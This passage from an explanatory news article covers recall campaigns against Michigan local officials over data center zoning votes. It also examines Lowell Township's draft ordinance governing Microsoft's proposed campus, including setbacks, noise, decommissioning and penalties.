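When voters in Augusta Township overturned its data center rezoning in August, residents had also filed petitions to recall all seven board members, and officials were still checking the signatures, WEMU reported. Forcing the rezoning vote had required one petition with signatures equal to 15% of the vote for governor, while recalling the whole board required seven petitions, each with signatures equal to 25% of that vote.

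The recall petitions in Lyon Township cited the board's decision to raise township employees' salaries, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Residents fight back* (2026), and didn't mention the data center. That may have made the wording easier to defend as factual, but it would have made it harder to interpret the result as voters' judgment on the data center. Aaron Rinehimer, an organizer, told Bridge Michigan that the group was discussing the May ballot.

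### The recall in Mason

The campaign in Mason began after Ferris and Mayor Russell Whipple voted on a zoning ordinance that would allow data centers, according to FOX 47's *Mason leaders face recall effort*. Ferris, who had served on the council for 18 years, told Bridge Michigan that the vote was meant to protect the city. She said Mason wanted regulations in place before a developer arrived, which is also why Meridian Township adopted its moratorium.

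Her opponents saw the ordinance as an invitation to data centers. Both views are understandable. A total ban would be legally risky, so an ordinance that regulates data centers usually has to allow them somewhere. Lowell's board could face the same complaint when it votes on its own rules.

Ingham County Clerk Barb Byrum rejected the signed petitions against Whipple because their wording differed from the version the election commission had approved. The organizers had to start again, too late for November. Paula Caltrider, of the group Michigan Citizens Against Data Centers, said they would aim for May 2027, according to WKAR's *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor* (2026). She said the group had kept copies of the names. Organizers can use them to find supporters but will need new signatures.

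Ferris's recall was due on the ballot on November 3. Ingham County's official results would show whether she kept her seat.

Mason voters eliminated one incumbent city council member, John Vercher, in the August primary, while two others advanced (Nelson, 2026, *Incumbent candidate eliminated in Mason City Council primary*). In October, the city put off a complete rewrite of its zoning until 2027, when new council members would be in office (Roth, 2026, *Mason postpones consideration of zoning rewrite until new City Council seated*).

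### What the recall campaigns cost

Voting for the moratorium might have spared Hale, Anderson and Thompson a recall campaign in June, but it would not have protected them permanently. Mason adopted a moratorium, but two of its officials still faced recall after voting on the rules that followed. Saline Township's board first refused to rezone land for the data center, then faced a recall attempt for settling the developer's lawsuit.

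Tom Hammond, Saline Township's supervisor, told Bridge Michigan that he had received hostile messages, including accusations that officials took bribes. City council members in Marshall, in southern Michigan, received death threats that Bridge Michigan described as credible. Sarah Mills, the University of Michigan planning professor, warned that recall campaigns could drive out experienced officials and make residents less willing to serve on local boards.

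Hammond also saw a benefit. Meetings that used to draw a handful of people now sometimes attract dozens, he said.

The failed petitions don't show whether voters would have kept these officials. In November, voters in Piqua, Ohio, overwhelmingly recalled three city commissioners and prohibited data center development, according to Ali (2026), in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*. But recalls that reach the ballot can also fail. Lyon Township voters kept all four officials who faced recall in 2022.

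### The draft ordinance

Lowell's working group presented its draft to the township board on November 16. The draft is nearly 30 pages long and sets requirements developers would have to meet before a project could go ahead, Meyer reported. It covers far more than the text amendment Microsoft proposed.

Its length says little about how strict it is. The effect on Microsoft will depend on the version the board adopts, especially its noise and water limits and whether it requires special land use review. Other provisions matter too:

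- **Location.** If the ordinance allows data centers only in the light industrial district, Microsoft will still need its rezoning. If it also allows them in planned unit developments, the company might be able to build under the site's existing zoning.
- **Power.** The township can regulate where substations and generators go and how much noise they make.
- **Decommissioning.** A developer could have to set money aside to remove the buildings if they become obsolete. The amount would need regular updates, because the campus would take ten years to build and could operate for decades.
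- **Penalties.** A small daily fine would mean little to Microsoft. Michigan law also treats a zoning violation as a nuisance that a court can order stopped, which is a more serious threat.

Setbacks, the minimum distances between buildings and the property line, could affect the layout more than any other rule. If the 237-acre site were a perfect square, each side would be about 3,200 feet long. A 150-foot setback, which Microsoft offered to commit to in Gaines Township, would put about 42 acres off limits to buildings. A 300-foot setback would put about 80 acres off limits, and a 1,000-foot setback about 203 acres. The real numbers would differ because the site is irregular and has wetlands. A very large setback could lead a developer to claim that the township had effectively banned data centers.

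### What happens to the draft next?

The usual steps for a text amendment can take nearly three months, so adoption before mid-February 2027 would be quick.

If the board adopts its own ordinance first and includes the light industrial district, Microsoft would no longer need its text amendment. It would still need the conditional rezoning to move its land into that district. Both the township's rules and Microsoft's commitments would then apply to the campus.

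Voters could also petition for a public vote on the ordinance. Residents who don't want any data center might do so because the ordinance would allow data centers, even if under strict rules. If voters rejected it, the township would still lack detailed standards, and a developer could more easily argue that the township's zoning unlawfully excluded data centers.

### Did the working group do as well as a pause?

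The group presented its draft 182 days after the board rejected the six-month moratorium, and the township does not appear to have approved any part of Microsoft's project in the meantime.

But the board's May vote did not guarantee this result. It depended on either the planning commission not sending Microsoft's request to the board over the summer or the board being willing to wait.

The working group let some residents help write the rules before any site plan came up for approval, which a moratorium alone would not have done. Mills told Bridge Michigan that residents usually get involved after a developer has designed a project, when they have less chance to change it.

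The township still has no detailed data center rules in force and no pause on applications. A short moratorium could pause them until rules take effect, but the board might need until January to adopt one.
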